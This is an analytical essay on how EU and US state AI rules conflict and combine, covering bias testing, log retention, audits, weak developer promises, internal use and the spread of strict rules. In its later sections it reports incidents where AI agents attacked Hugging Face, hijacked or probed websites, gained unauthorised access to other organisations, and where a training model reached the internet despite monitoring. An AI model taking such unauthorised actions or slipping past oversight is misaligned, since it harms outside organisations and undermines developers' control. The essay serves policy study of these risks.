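The estimates are so uncertain that the 95% interval for every difference includes zero. The rules also may not have caused the differences, because buyers and safety ratings push manufacturers beyond the legal minimum too. If the central estimates are right, which set of rules is safer depends on the mix of crashes. In the US, European cars would have the lower overall risk if rollovers made up less than about 17% of these crashes, and American cars would if rollovers made up more.

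Nothing in the comparison suggests that a car must do badly in rollovers to do well in side crashes. A manufacturer might be able to combine the better features of both, as the strictest-rule approach requires. A helmet maker has much less freedom to do this because both standards apply to the same few centimetres of foam.

### What counts as a conflict in law

Courts use a narrower idea of conflict than engineers do. In *Florida Lime and Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), the US Supreme Court considered a California law against selling avocados with less than 8% oil. Federal rules based the maturity of Florida avocados on picking date, size and weight, not oil content. California therefore barred the sale of some fruit that met the federal rules, and the growers argued that federal law overrode the state law.

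The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Federal law automatically displaces state law where obeying both is a "physical impossibility", but the growers could obey both by leaving their fruit on the tree until it contained enough oil. The Court said a true conflict would arise if federal law banned avocados with more than 7% oil while California banned those with less than 8%, because no avocado could satisfy both.

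Companies can usually avoid a conflict between two laws by leaving the market, but the Court has since ruled that they don't have to. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), federal law barred a generic drug maker from changing a drug or its label, while New Hampshire law in effect required a safer one. The Court held that the company could not obey both laws, even though it could have stopped selling the drug. Federal law can also override a state law that obstructs its purpose, which is a looser test than whether a company can obey both.

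If two rules conflict only when it is impossible to comply with both, the American helmet standards never conflicted. Five of the 24 helmets passed the hardest tests of both, and a manufacturer could always give up Snell certification, which no law required. Snell is right in this sense to deny a "real conflict". But a designer still had to weigh protection in one kind of crash against protection in another, and a court looking only for impossibility would miss that tradeoff.

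The test is also of limited use to an AI developer under several regimes. It resolves conflicts between American federal and state law, but not between New York and EU law. In that case, the developer may have to sell different versions or leave one market. Within a single legal system, lawmakers can often remove a conflict by writing an exception, as EU lawmakers have done for several AI duties. Writing an exception is easier than making a helmet thicker.

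### Testing for bias with sensitive data

Suppose a company sells a tool that screens job applicants. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 belong to an ethnic minority. The tool recommends 15 of those 100 (15%) and 285 of the other 900 (about 32%). The gap is large, but a company that does not know the applicants' ethnicity sees only that the tool recommended 300 of the 1,000. Keeping ethnicity out of the tool's inputs doesn't prevent the gap, because a postcode or the name of a school may carry much of the same information.

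The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take measures against them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits using data on ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and several other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but it is a weak basis for checking a hiring tool for bias, because applicants who need a job may not feel free to refuse, and if many do refuse, those who agree may not be typical.

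Taken alone, these two duties could conflict, since a provider might be unable to find a bias without data it may not use. The AI Act reconciled them from the start, in Article 10(5). A provider of a high-risk system could use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider had to restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended.

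The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The standard of strict necessity still applies. Before the change, the AI Act did not require a company to test for bias if its system was not high-risk, so the two laws did not conflict for that company. But privacy law could still stop it from voluntarily running a useful test, and the amendment removes much of that obstacle.

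Testing the hiring tool still creates a privacy risk, because the company has to assemble a file of applicants' ethnicity that it would otherwise not hold, and someone could steal it. If the company deletes the file after correcting the bias, it has to collect new data to find out whether the bias has returned. Because of the ban on sharing, an outside auditor cannot simply take a copy to check the company's figures. A compliance team that took the strictest line on privacy, and never held sensitive data, would avoid these problems but would not discover the gap between 15% and 32%.

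### Keeping logs and deleting data

Retention periods come closest to the Court's hypothetical avocado case, in which no one could obey both rules. The strictest rule for investigating accidents requires keeping records the longest, while the strictest privacy rule requires deleting them the soonest. A company that tries to follow both may have to keep records for longer than it is allowed to.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must record events automatically, and its provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires and gives people a right to have it erased. If a job applicant asks the hiring company to erase all their data after three weeks, the two laws seem to require opposite things.

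The right to erasure does not apply where EU or national law obliges the company to keep the data. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Read too literally, these exceptions are circular, because each law yields to the other. The sensible reading is that the company keeps the entries it needs to trace how the system worked, for the required period, and erases the rest. It can also reduce the problem in advance by logging a code instead of a name, and by not copying an applicant's full CV into the log when a record of the event would be enough.

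The rules can therefore be reconciled, but the company has to compromise on both detail and privacy. A log with less in it may lack details that an investigator later needs, while a fuller one exposes more people if it leaks. The 2026 Omnibus did not resolve this trade-off. It kept the six-month minimum but postponed it along with the other high-risk duties. Until the minimum applies, a company that keeps personal data in its logs needs a different justification under the GDPR.

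The GDPR lets a company refuse to delete data that it is legally required to keep, but only if the requirement comes from EU or member-state law. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge, hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. Although the order did not concern safety, a safety investigation could lead to a similar one. The American order didn't qualify for the GDPR's exception for legal requirements, but a separate exception, for data needed in legal claims, might have applied. If it did not, OpenAI could not have obeyed both the court and a European user's valid deletion request. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September, before any court had to decide whether the second exception applied.

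### Publishing safety details and protecting security

Under the American state laws, large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks that cover how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. A detailed enough account of those protections would help a thief, and a full description of the filter that blocks questions about weapons would help people get around it. The laws are meant to make developers both inform the public and keep their models secure, but one document can't fully do both.

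A rule that requires developers to publish safety documents doesn't have to conflict with one that requires them to protect security, because the laws let developers withhold sensitive details. Under California's SB 53, a developer may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Under the EU code, only the AI Office receives the full documents, and signatories publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The 2026 Omnibus did not change this arrangement for general-purpose models.

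A developer can therefore legally comply with both duties, but it has to decide first how much to redact. Redaction can protect a good safeguard or hide a poor one, and readers of the published version often can't tell which. Some choices are fairly easy. For example, a developer can publish that its filter missed 4% of dangerous requests in testing without publishing the requests themselves. It is harder to describe the defences around the model weights in enough detail for outsiders to judge them without helping an attacker. In that case, a confidential reader, such as the AI Office or an Illinois auditor, can examine more than the public can, as long as it keeps the documents secure.

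## What the combined AI duties leave uncovered

A developer under all four AI regimes could adopt the strictest version of each duty as its safety programme. Apart from incident reporting, the combined duties would look roughly like this.

| Duty | Most demanding version | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A state-of-the-art framework for every systemic risk, with the states' ten topics in detail | EU code, New York |
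| Evaluation | Tests for systemic risks by a team with enough time, computing power and access to the model | EU code |
| Outside assessment | Independent evaluators for each new frontier model, with an exception for models similar to or safer than earlier ones | EU code |
| Security | Protection of the weights against insiders and non-state outsiders, and against a model that tries to copy itself out | EU code |
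| Model report | A report to the AI Office that justifies the remaining risk, and a public summary of the risk assessments | EU code, all three states |
| Audit | A yearly independent check that the developer followed its framework and published its reports | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Whistleblowing | An anonymous internal channel, and protection for staff who report a danger or a breach | California, Illinois, EU code |

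The combined duties would make a serious programme, and no single regime requires all of them. But most of them require the developer to study, record or disclose a danger. The EU code also requires safeguards that keep the risk acceptable, though the developer has a large say in what counts as acceptable.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

An AI developer largely chooses how much danger it will accept, unlike a factory, which does not choose its own discharge limit. SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what they disclose, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Assembly.

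The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to define levels of risk in advance and to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Each signatory still sets its own levels and makes the first judgement, though it must then justify that judgement to the AI Office, which can challenge it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its binding framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. It has three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the highest tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. OpenAI may still deploy such a model if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", after considering how likely and how large the harm would be and allowing for its safeguards.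 The framework gives no figure for those levels and describes deciding whether a model has reached a tier as a "holistic judgment".

The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks named in the EU code, and describes OpenAI's approach to it as exploratory. Most of the tiers for loss of control are also exploratory.

There is a good argument for leaving these decisions to developers for now. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, explains that regulating too early may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting too long leaves society exposed. California lets companies design their own practices, since they hold much of the expertise, and requires them to publish evidence that the government can check. A legislature could set a numerical limit on AI risk now, but nobody could reliably measure whether a model met it. The drawback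 of leaving the decision to a company is that it gains from an early release and would bear only part of the harm from a disaster.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that its successor, SB 53, left both out. According to an Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 called for developers to disclose information about their ability to shut a model down but did not require them to have that ability.

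### What an audit can find

An outside audit of a developer can check whether the company followed required steps (a procedural audit) or whether the resulting system is safe (a substantive audit).

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to try 500 dangerous requests on each new model, and to release the model only if the safety filter misses 25 or fewer. The filter misses 20. A procedural auditor checks that staff ran the test, counted correctly and had the authority to stop the release. A substantive assessor would also ask whether 25 misses are too many to allow and whether the requests resemble those of a determined attacker. The developer can pass the procedural audit even if slight rewording gets half of the requests past the filter, because it never promised to test reworded requests.

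METR reads the Illinois audit as procedural because the statute does not require the auditor to assess a model's actual safety. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads it the same way. The centre supports the law, but calls the audit relatively modest and warns that nobody can meaningfully audit vague commitments. Its example is a promise, typical of several laboratories, that the company "may also solicit external expert input". OpenAI's binding framework has a nearly identical sentence, which an auditor could not find OpenAI in breach of even if it consulted no experts.

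Still, a procedural audit could settle some disputes. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by ignoring its own framework. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for any major model since May, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its *Preparedness Framework*, and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks. That rating gives outsiders much of the information a cyber tier would have given. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, so outsiders had no substitute for a loss-of-control tier.

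The framework's wording makes the case harder to judge. One passage commits OpenAI to reviewing the tiers for each category before accepting a risk, but another says OpenAI estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI might have assigned tiers and kept them internal, or decided they were not practicable. An Illinois auditor could demand the records, and would have to state whether OpenAI had substantially complied and explain any material departure. The first such audit will come in 2028 at the earliest.

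The EU code's outside evaluators come closer to a substantive check because they test the model itself. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a voluntary pilot in which the company invited Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026 to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The pilot covers questions that the Illinois audit leaves out, but a company can narrow or end a voluntary arrangement.

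An earlier investigation shows how much the terms matter. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. Their report contained much about the agents, about 700 of which joined the attack, but little about OpenAI itself.

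### Harms and developers outside the definitions

Some dangers remain after a developer has met every applicable rule, because the rules' definitions exclude them. Suppose a chatbot gives bad medical advice to 200 people in separate conversations, and all of them die. Under the three state laws this is not a catastrophe, since no single incident killed more than 50 people and the model did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or escape control, so the developer's framework need not mention the danger. The EU code might require a signatory to assess it as a risk to public health, so the combined duties protect people better in this case than any of the state laws alone. Product liability and consumer law also apply, though mostly after the harm.

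Merging the regimes into one document can weaken this advantage. OpenAI's framework uses one definition of severe harm for both California and the EU, and the only figures in it are California's, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The definition uses the word "including", so OpenAI can count smaller harms, but staff working from a single document with one pair of numbers may well treat those numbers as the minimum.

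Smaller developers are exempt from many of the combined duties. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations must publish a basic report in California and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework or the audit Illinois requires of larger developers. If it also sells the model in the EU, European rules impose most of the missing duties. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations is below every threshold, and only the AI Office could make it subject to the duties. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a model trained with this much may later be able to do what only covered models can do today.

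The duties are even harder to apply to models that anyone can download. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that countless such models are already available to download and manipulate, many of them from overseas. Someone who removes a model's safeguards with a little extra training does not become a frontier developer under the state laws. The original developer may have met all its duties, but those duties don't bind the person who changed the model.

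### Use inside the company before release

Many of the duties, including the main reports on a new model, apply only when the developer is about to release the model outside the company. Until then, the developer may use it internally for months to write code, run experiments and operate the company's own systems.

The regimes do address this period. State frameworks must address the risks of internal use, and California's quarterly summaries cover them too, although the statute, as quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, also lets a developer specify "another reasonable schedule". Developers submit the summaries to the state confidentially, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. A summary that arrives in December can inform officials of a risk from October too late for them to prevent harm in November.

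OpenAI's framework applies its risk process to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. It doesn't say which cases. The older *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI did not write to satisfy the law, makes a stronger promise about internal use. It requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

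The July attack tested California's rules because OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved. Lawyers and journalists had disagreed about whether OpenAI had to report it. In August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The site also reports that SB 53 didn't cover incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website. New York and Illinois use California's definition of an incident, so their laws would probably not have covered these events either.

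Employees could fill part of this gap by warning the authorities, but their protection is narrowest for dangers that break no law, where it might matter most. In California, any employee may report a breach of the law without retaliation, but the special protection for reporting a lawful catastrophic danger covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing such risks. An engineer outside the safety team therefore has less protection when reporting a dangerous experiment if it is lawful. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrowing to late amendments.

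### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 can fine large developers for breaking commitments that they mostly chose themselves, which gives them a reason to promise less.

Suppose a developer promises that outside experts will test every new model for eight weeks, then breaks the law by cutting one test to five weeks after a rival releases early. A second developer promises only that it "may" consult experts, so it complies even though it consults none. The first developer has almost certainly been more careful, but it is the only one that can be fined, which gives its lawyers an obvious reason to recommend the second developer's wording next year.

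The Illinois audit may strengthen this incentive. From 2028, an outside auditor will compare the company's conduct with its promises and report any material departures. The company will have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A precise promise will then be more likely to lead to an embarrassing finding, which a vague promise would avoid. Adding the strictest audit to the combined duties could therefore weaken the frameworks that the audit is supposed to enforce.

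Several things discourage companies from promising less in their safety frameworks to avoid violations. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to rewrite its policy. Bad publicity and questions from investors probably matter more, but a framework that promises nothing can also lead to both. New York requires detail, and the EU code prescribes many measures that a signatory must include. The fuller version that OpenAI sends to the AI Office may also be firmer than its public summary.

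OpenAI's documents suggest that it may have been trying to reduce its legal exposure, but they don't settle the matter. In February 2026 a watchdog alleged that the company had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and, as Fortune (2026) reported, said that its safety report for the model had clarified ambiguous language in the *Preparedness Framework*. Three months later it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet "the baseline legal requirements". OpenAI could also have been preparing for EU enforcement, which was to begin that August and called for a document in the EU code's terms.

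### Anthropic's binding and voluntary policies

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic separated its Frontier Compliance Framework, which meets the legal duties, from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from 2023 and remains voluntary. Anthropic said the RSP would continue to set out what it believed best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". It also said much of the binding framework grew out of practices it had followed for years.

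The innocent reading is quite plausible. Legal definitions change slowly, and a company may want to try a new way of measuring risk without first checking whether doing so creates a liability. If every ambitious statement could lead to a fine, Anthropic might make fewer of them, and the public would learn less about what the company considers good practice. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53, which would be an odd choice for a company that mainly wanted to avoid enforceable promises.

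Less charitably, the arrangement lets a company advertise more promises than it must answer for in court. The voluntary promises still carry some legal risk, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could breach that rule. But it can weaken the policy and then describe the new version truthfully.

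Anthropic revised the RSP in February 2026. KQED reported in July that the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that have weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. Because the RSP is voluntary, weakening a promise in it does not by itself breach SB 53.

Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew. That protection covers commitments in the binding framework, but a developer may still make material changes to the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic had put a promise to pause in its binding framework, it could still have removed the promise, though it would have had to explain why.

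The separation probably did not cause the revision. The RSP was voluntary for more than two years before SB 53 took effect, and four companies with different legal arrangements all retreated from the same kind of promise. Competition is a simpler explanation, because a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, which may continue the work it considered too dangerous. But the case does show that the combined duties did not cover this commitment, one of the few that could have stopped a dangerous model during development.

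### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The model was still in training and was supposed to work offline. OpenAI stopped that training run first and then extended the pause to others, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

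The table shows the most likely reading of what the law required, assuming that the event injured nobody and that no model weights left the company.

| Regime | Prevent it | Report it | Publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only as far as OpenAI's own framework promised | Probably not | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Partly, if the model was meant for the EU market | Probably not | No |
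| New York and Illinois | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

In California, the relevant promise is OpenAI's statement about security, in its framework, that models run in isolated environments "with restricted egress by default", meaning restricted outgoing connections. OpenAI did restrict the connections, but the restriction failed. A prosecutor could argue that the promise implied an effective restriction, but OpenAI could reply that it had promised a control without promising that it would be perfect.

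OpenAI probably had no duty to file an incident report either. If breaking into another company in July did not meet California's reporting threshold, limited internet access in September was unlikely to meet it. This is an inference, because Snow's statement concerned the July attack. A report could have been required if the model had deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. OpenAI may also have told regulators privately, for instance in a summary about internal use.

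The EU code comes closest to requiring the pause itself. Loss of control is one of its four named risks, and a signatory that no longer considers a risk acceptable may not simply continue development. But this duty would have applied only after OpenAI itself judged the risk unacceptable. The code's security measures are less relevant because they mainly protect the weights from theft, including by the model, and a model can misuse an internet connection without stealing its weights.

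OpenAI paused training and published an account, though none of the regimes clearly required either. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the company's second halt in three months and that OpenAI expected to need more. The laws may have had some indirect influence, since by September OpenAI was facing an investigation by California's attorney general and pressure from lawmakers, which gave it reasons to be seen acting carefully. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much this mattered compared with the engineers' own alarm.

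OpenAI's later changes are also stronger than anything in the table of combined duties. OpenAI says its frontier training now has no live internet access and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company reviews a model before staff may use it and again before release. None of the four regimes requires the 35-second stop, so OpenAI could lawfully abandon it.

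OpenAI itself has argued that the law should cover more. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that in August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for possible serious incidents and to strengthen security throughout development. OpenAI then wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to make developers secure the systems they control.

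OpenAI's requests are good evidence of a gap for two reasons. The company knows what the current rules required of it, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that it had opposed the law. But OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because a rule requiring controls it has already built would cost its competitors more than it would cost OpenAI.

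### Evidence from enforcement and ratings

SB 53's one visible effect is that outsiders can now compare a developer's conduct with a published, binding promise. The Midas Project's complaint relied on such a comparison. There is no direct evidence yet that the law has made any model safer.

There is little record of enforcement. Fortune reported that in February the responsible Californian department would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced an investigation into the July attack. Press accounts of these cases up to mid-September mention no fine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

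Incident reports don't help much either. California is due to publish anonymised yearly summaries only from 2027, so there is no public count yet. Even then, a low count could mean that little went wrong or that the definition of an incident excluded what did. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the system for evaluating models.

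The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. No published evidence links its action since then to a change in how any developer tests, secures or releases a model. Four months is a short time to open a case, let alone measure its effect.

Outside ratings provide more information about company practice but little about what caused it. The Future of Life Institute's index assesses nine leading companies twice a year, but it covers risk broadly rather than measuring compliance with the EU code. No rating isolates the code's effect by comparing signatories before and after they signed. The closest available comparison involves companies' promises to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code's safety chapter and Meta has not, but all four had weakened or abandoned such promises, according to the index.

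## Whether companies apply the strictest rule everywhere

People outside California, New York, Illinois and the EU benefit from the combined duties only if developers choose to follow them elsewhere. The EU's AI Act will require bias checks on a hiring tool sold in France, but not on one sold only in Brazil. A company that sells in both countries may still use the checked version in Brazil, because maintaining two versions may cost more than selling one everywhere.

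### The California and Brussels effects

California's limits on car emissions have often been stricter than the federal ones. According to the usual account, carmakers found it cheaper to build all American cars to California's limits than to build two versions, so drivers in Ohio got cleaner cars without any change in Ohio's law.

Scholars usually credit the political scientist David Vogel with the term "California effect". According to Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, Vogel's book *Trading Up* (1995) described how strict rules in one place gave companies a reason to lobby for similar rules in others, partly because a company that already complied would gain an advantage over local competitors. Frankenreiter says Vogel did not suggest that carmakers redesigned cars for states without such rules, though the effect is usually described that way.

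The evidence on legislatures is mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found signs of such "trading up" in developing countries that export cars to places with stricter emission standards. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined what industries in American states spent on cutting pollution from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California".

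The legal scholar Anu Bradford applied the idea to the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), arguing that the EU can export its rules without help from international institutions or other governments. When companies follow EU rules abroad by choice, Bradford calls it a *de facto* Brussels effect. When foreign governments copy the rules, she calls it *de jure*. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gave five conditions for a jurisdiction to have this kind of influence:

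- It has a consumer market so large that few global companies can afford to leave it.
- Its regulators have the skill and the power to enforce rules.
- Its politicians want strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Investors can take their capital to another country.
- Companies can't divide their production or conduct by market, or would lose money by doing so.

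Bradford thinks the last condition best explains why companies follow one rule globally in some fields and several in others. Sometimes the law prevents companies from dividing their business by country, as with a global merger, which they can't complete in one country and abandon in another. Sometimes the technology prevents it, or a second production line costs too much. Companies that could divide their products may still choose not to, because they want a single global brand or don't want customers elsewhere to feel less protected than Europeans.

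### When one version is cheaper than two

The cost argument fits in a short formula. Let *c* be the extra cost of making one unit to the strict rule, *q* the number of units the firm sells each year in laxer places, and *F* the yearly cost of keeping a second, laxer version. The firm sells one version everywhere if

*c* × *q* < *F*

Suppose a firm sells 3 million units a year in places with laxer rules, and making a second version for those places would cost $10 million a year. Applying the strict rule everywhere is cheaper if the rule adds less than about $3.33 to the cost of each unit. At $2 a unit, applying it everywhere costs an extra $6 million a year, so the firm sells one version, but at $5 a unit it costs $15 million, so the firm sells two.

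Some companies apply the strictest rule everywhere, while others make different versions for different markets. Furniture makers sold sofas built to California's fire standard across the United States, but helmet makers made separate versions without Snell certification for European riders.

The result changes if customers in places with laxer rules will pay $2 more for the safer unit, because its net extra cost then falls from $5 to $3. Applying the strict rule everywhere now costs $9 million, and the firm goes back to selling one version. Frankenreiter separates this from the earlier one-version case because the foreign customers here want the stricter product, whereas before they may simply have paid more for it.

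The formula also ignores the firm's option to leave the strict market. Suppose the firm would earn $8 million a year there before paying for either arrangement. If the strict rule costs $2 a unit, the cheaper arrangement costs $6 million and the firm stays. At $5 a unit, the cheaper arrangement costs $10 million and the firm does better to withdraw. The increase changes the result from a safer product everywhere to no product in the strict market and a product built to the laxer rule everywhere else.

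### What websites did after the GDPR

The best evidence on whether companies apply digital rules outside the places that require them comes from the GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018. The law does not cover an American company's dealings with its American customers. Google and Facebook nevertheless rewrote their privacy policies for users everywhere, and many commentators took this as proof of a Brussels effect.

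Frankenreiter tested whether other companies did the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites roughly every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were popular American sites whose operators were outside the EU. In the two weeks around the GDPR's start, these sites added text amounting to almost 20% of their policies on average, far more than at any other time in the study.

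But much of the new text did not benefit Americans. Pinterest's American policy listed rights to see, correct and delete personal data, but introduced them with "If you're an EEA user", meaning a user in the European Economic Area. Amazon changed the policies on its European sites but not the one on its American site.

Frankenreiter used a sample of 150 American sites whose policies had been checked by hand for nine GDPR requirements, such as a right to erasure. By October 2018, 52 of the sites promised more than half of the nine to European visitors, but only 10 promised as much to Americans. Of 96 European sites, 73 met more than half.

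Privacy policies are promises, and a company might quietly treat Americans better than its policy requires. The privacy professionals Frankenreiter interviewed thought this rare.

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) measured websites' behavior rather than their promises. When a page loads, it usually contacts other companies' servers, for instance to fetch advertisements or count visitors, and those companies can use the contact to collect data. The researchers recorded these contacts for 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They then estimated the immediate change in these contacts when the GDPR took effect, allowing for existing trends.

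| Website's location | Its audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is the evidence for a Brussels effect. Sites in that group contacted about 15 outside domains each, so a fall of 2.2% is roughly one domain fewer for every three sites. But by November 2018 these sites were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their cookie use had also returned to its earlier level by October, while it stayed down in the other three groups.

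Peukert and colleagues had no comparison group that was sure to be unaffected by the GDPR, so they don't make a strong causal claim. Even if the GDPR caused the fall, firms may not have been trying to avoid the cost of running two versions. They point out that firms outside the EU were unsure at the time whether the law covered them. Some may have cut back as a precaution and relaxed once the risk looked small.

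A third group of researchers found more uniformity. Of the 177 firms they studied, 75% used exactly the same privacy policy for EU and US residents, according to NYU Law's *Catching Spills*. In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) consider this consistent with the cost of following different standards within one firm. But the Pinterest example shows that one policy can grant different rights to different readers, so the 75% figure probably overstates how many firms treated Americans like Europeans. A physical presence in the EU was the strongest predictor of a spillover. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis suggest that European staff who take the GDPR seriously may influence their American colleagues, an explanation that has little to do with the cost of a second policy.

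The formula also predicts that small firms are more likely to apply one version everywhere, because a small *q* makes a second version less likely to be worth its fixed cost. Frankenreiter found the reverse among the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies. He estimated that a typical shopping site with 22 million monthly visits had a 24% chance of giving everyone the same rights, compared with 40% for one with 113 million. A dating site with 22 million visits had an 81% chance. Seventy sites is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that companies extend privacy rights when their customers care about privacy or the public is watching. In Peukert and colleagues' data, by contrast, the cuts came mostly from less popular sites, as the formula would predict.

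The findings may differ because the studies measured practices with different costs. Removing an advertising tool from a web page removes it for every visitor, unless someone builds a second page. A right to erasure costs the company something each time a customer uses it, and the company can limit that right to Europeans with one sentence.

### Which AI safeguards are costly to vary

An AI developer that removes dangerous biology texts from its training data has to train a second model to offer a version without that safeguard. If the second training run costs $100 million and the safeguard adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, the developer will sell the safer model everywhere. Now suppose the safeguard is a separate filter that costs a tenth of a cent per answer, and users in places with laxer rules request 20 billion answers a year. Running the filter in those places costs $20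 million a year, while a switch that turns it off by country might cost $1 million. On cost alone, the developer will turn the filter off there.

| Safeguard or duty | What a second version requires | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous data before training | Another training run | Same everywhere |
| Protecting the model's weights from theft | A less secure copy, which endangers the model everywhere | Same everywhere |
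| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | Nothing, but the tests cover every copy of the same model | Same wherever that model is sold |
| Filters, age checks and default settings | A switch by country | May vary |
| Reports to a regulator | A decision not to file elsewhere | Varies |
| Release date | A decision not to launch | Varies |

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, use "early forking" for the costly way to make separate versions of a system, which is to change a basic feature early in development and then maintain two systems in parallel. Developers have some control over whether a rule leads to early forking. If a law requires a model to refuse certain requests, the developer can train the refusals into the model or add a filter on top. A company that wants to keep a looser version for other markets has a reason to prefer the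 filter, even if the trained safeguard would be harder to remove. Some trained safeguards can also be varied more cheaply, because a developer can make a second version by training an existing model further.

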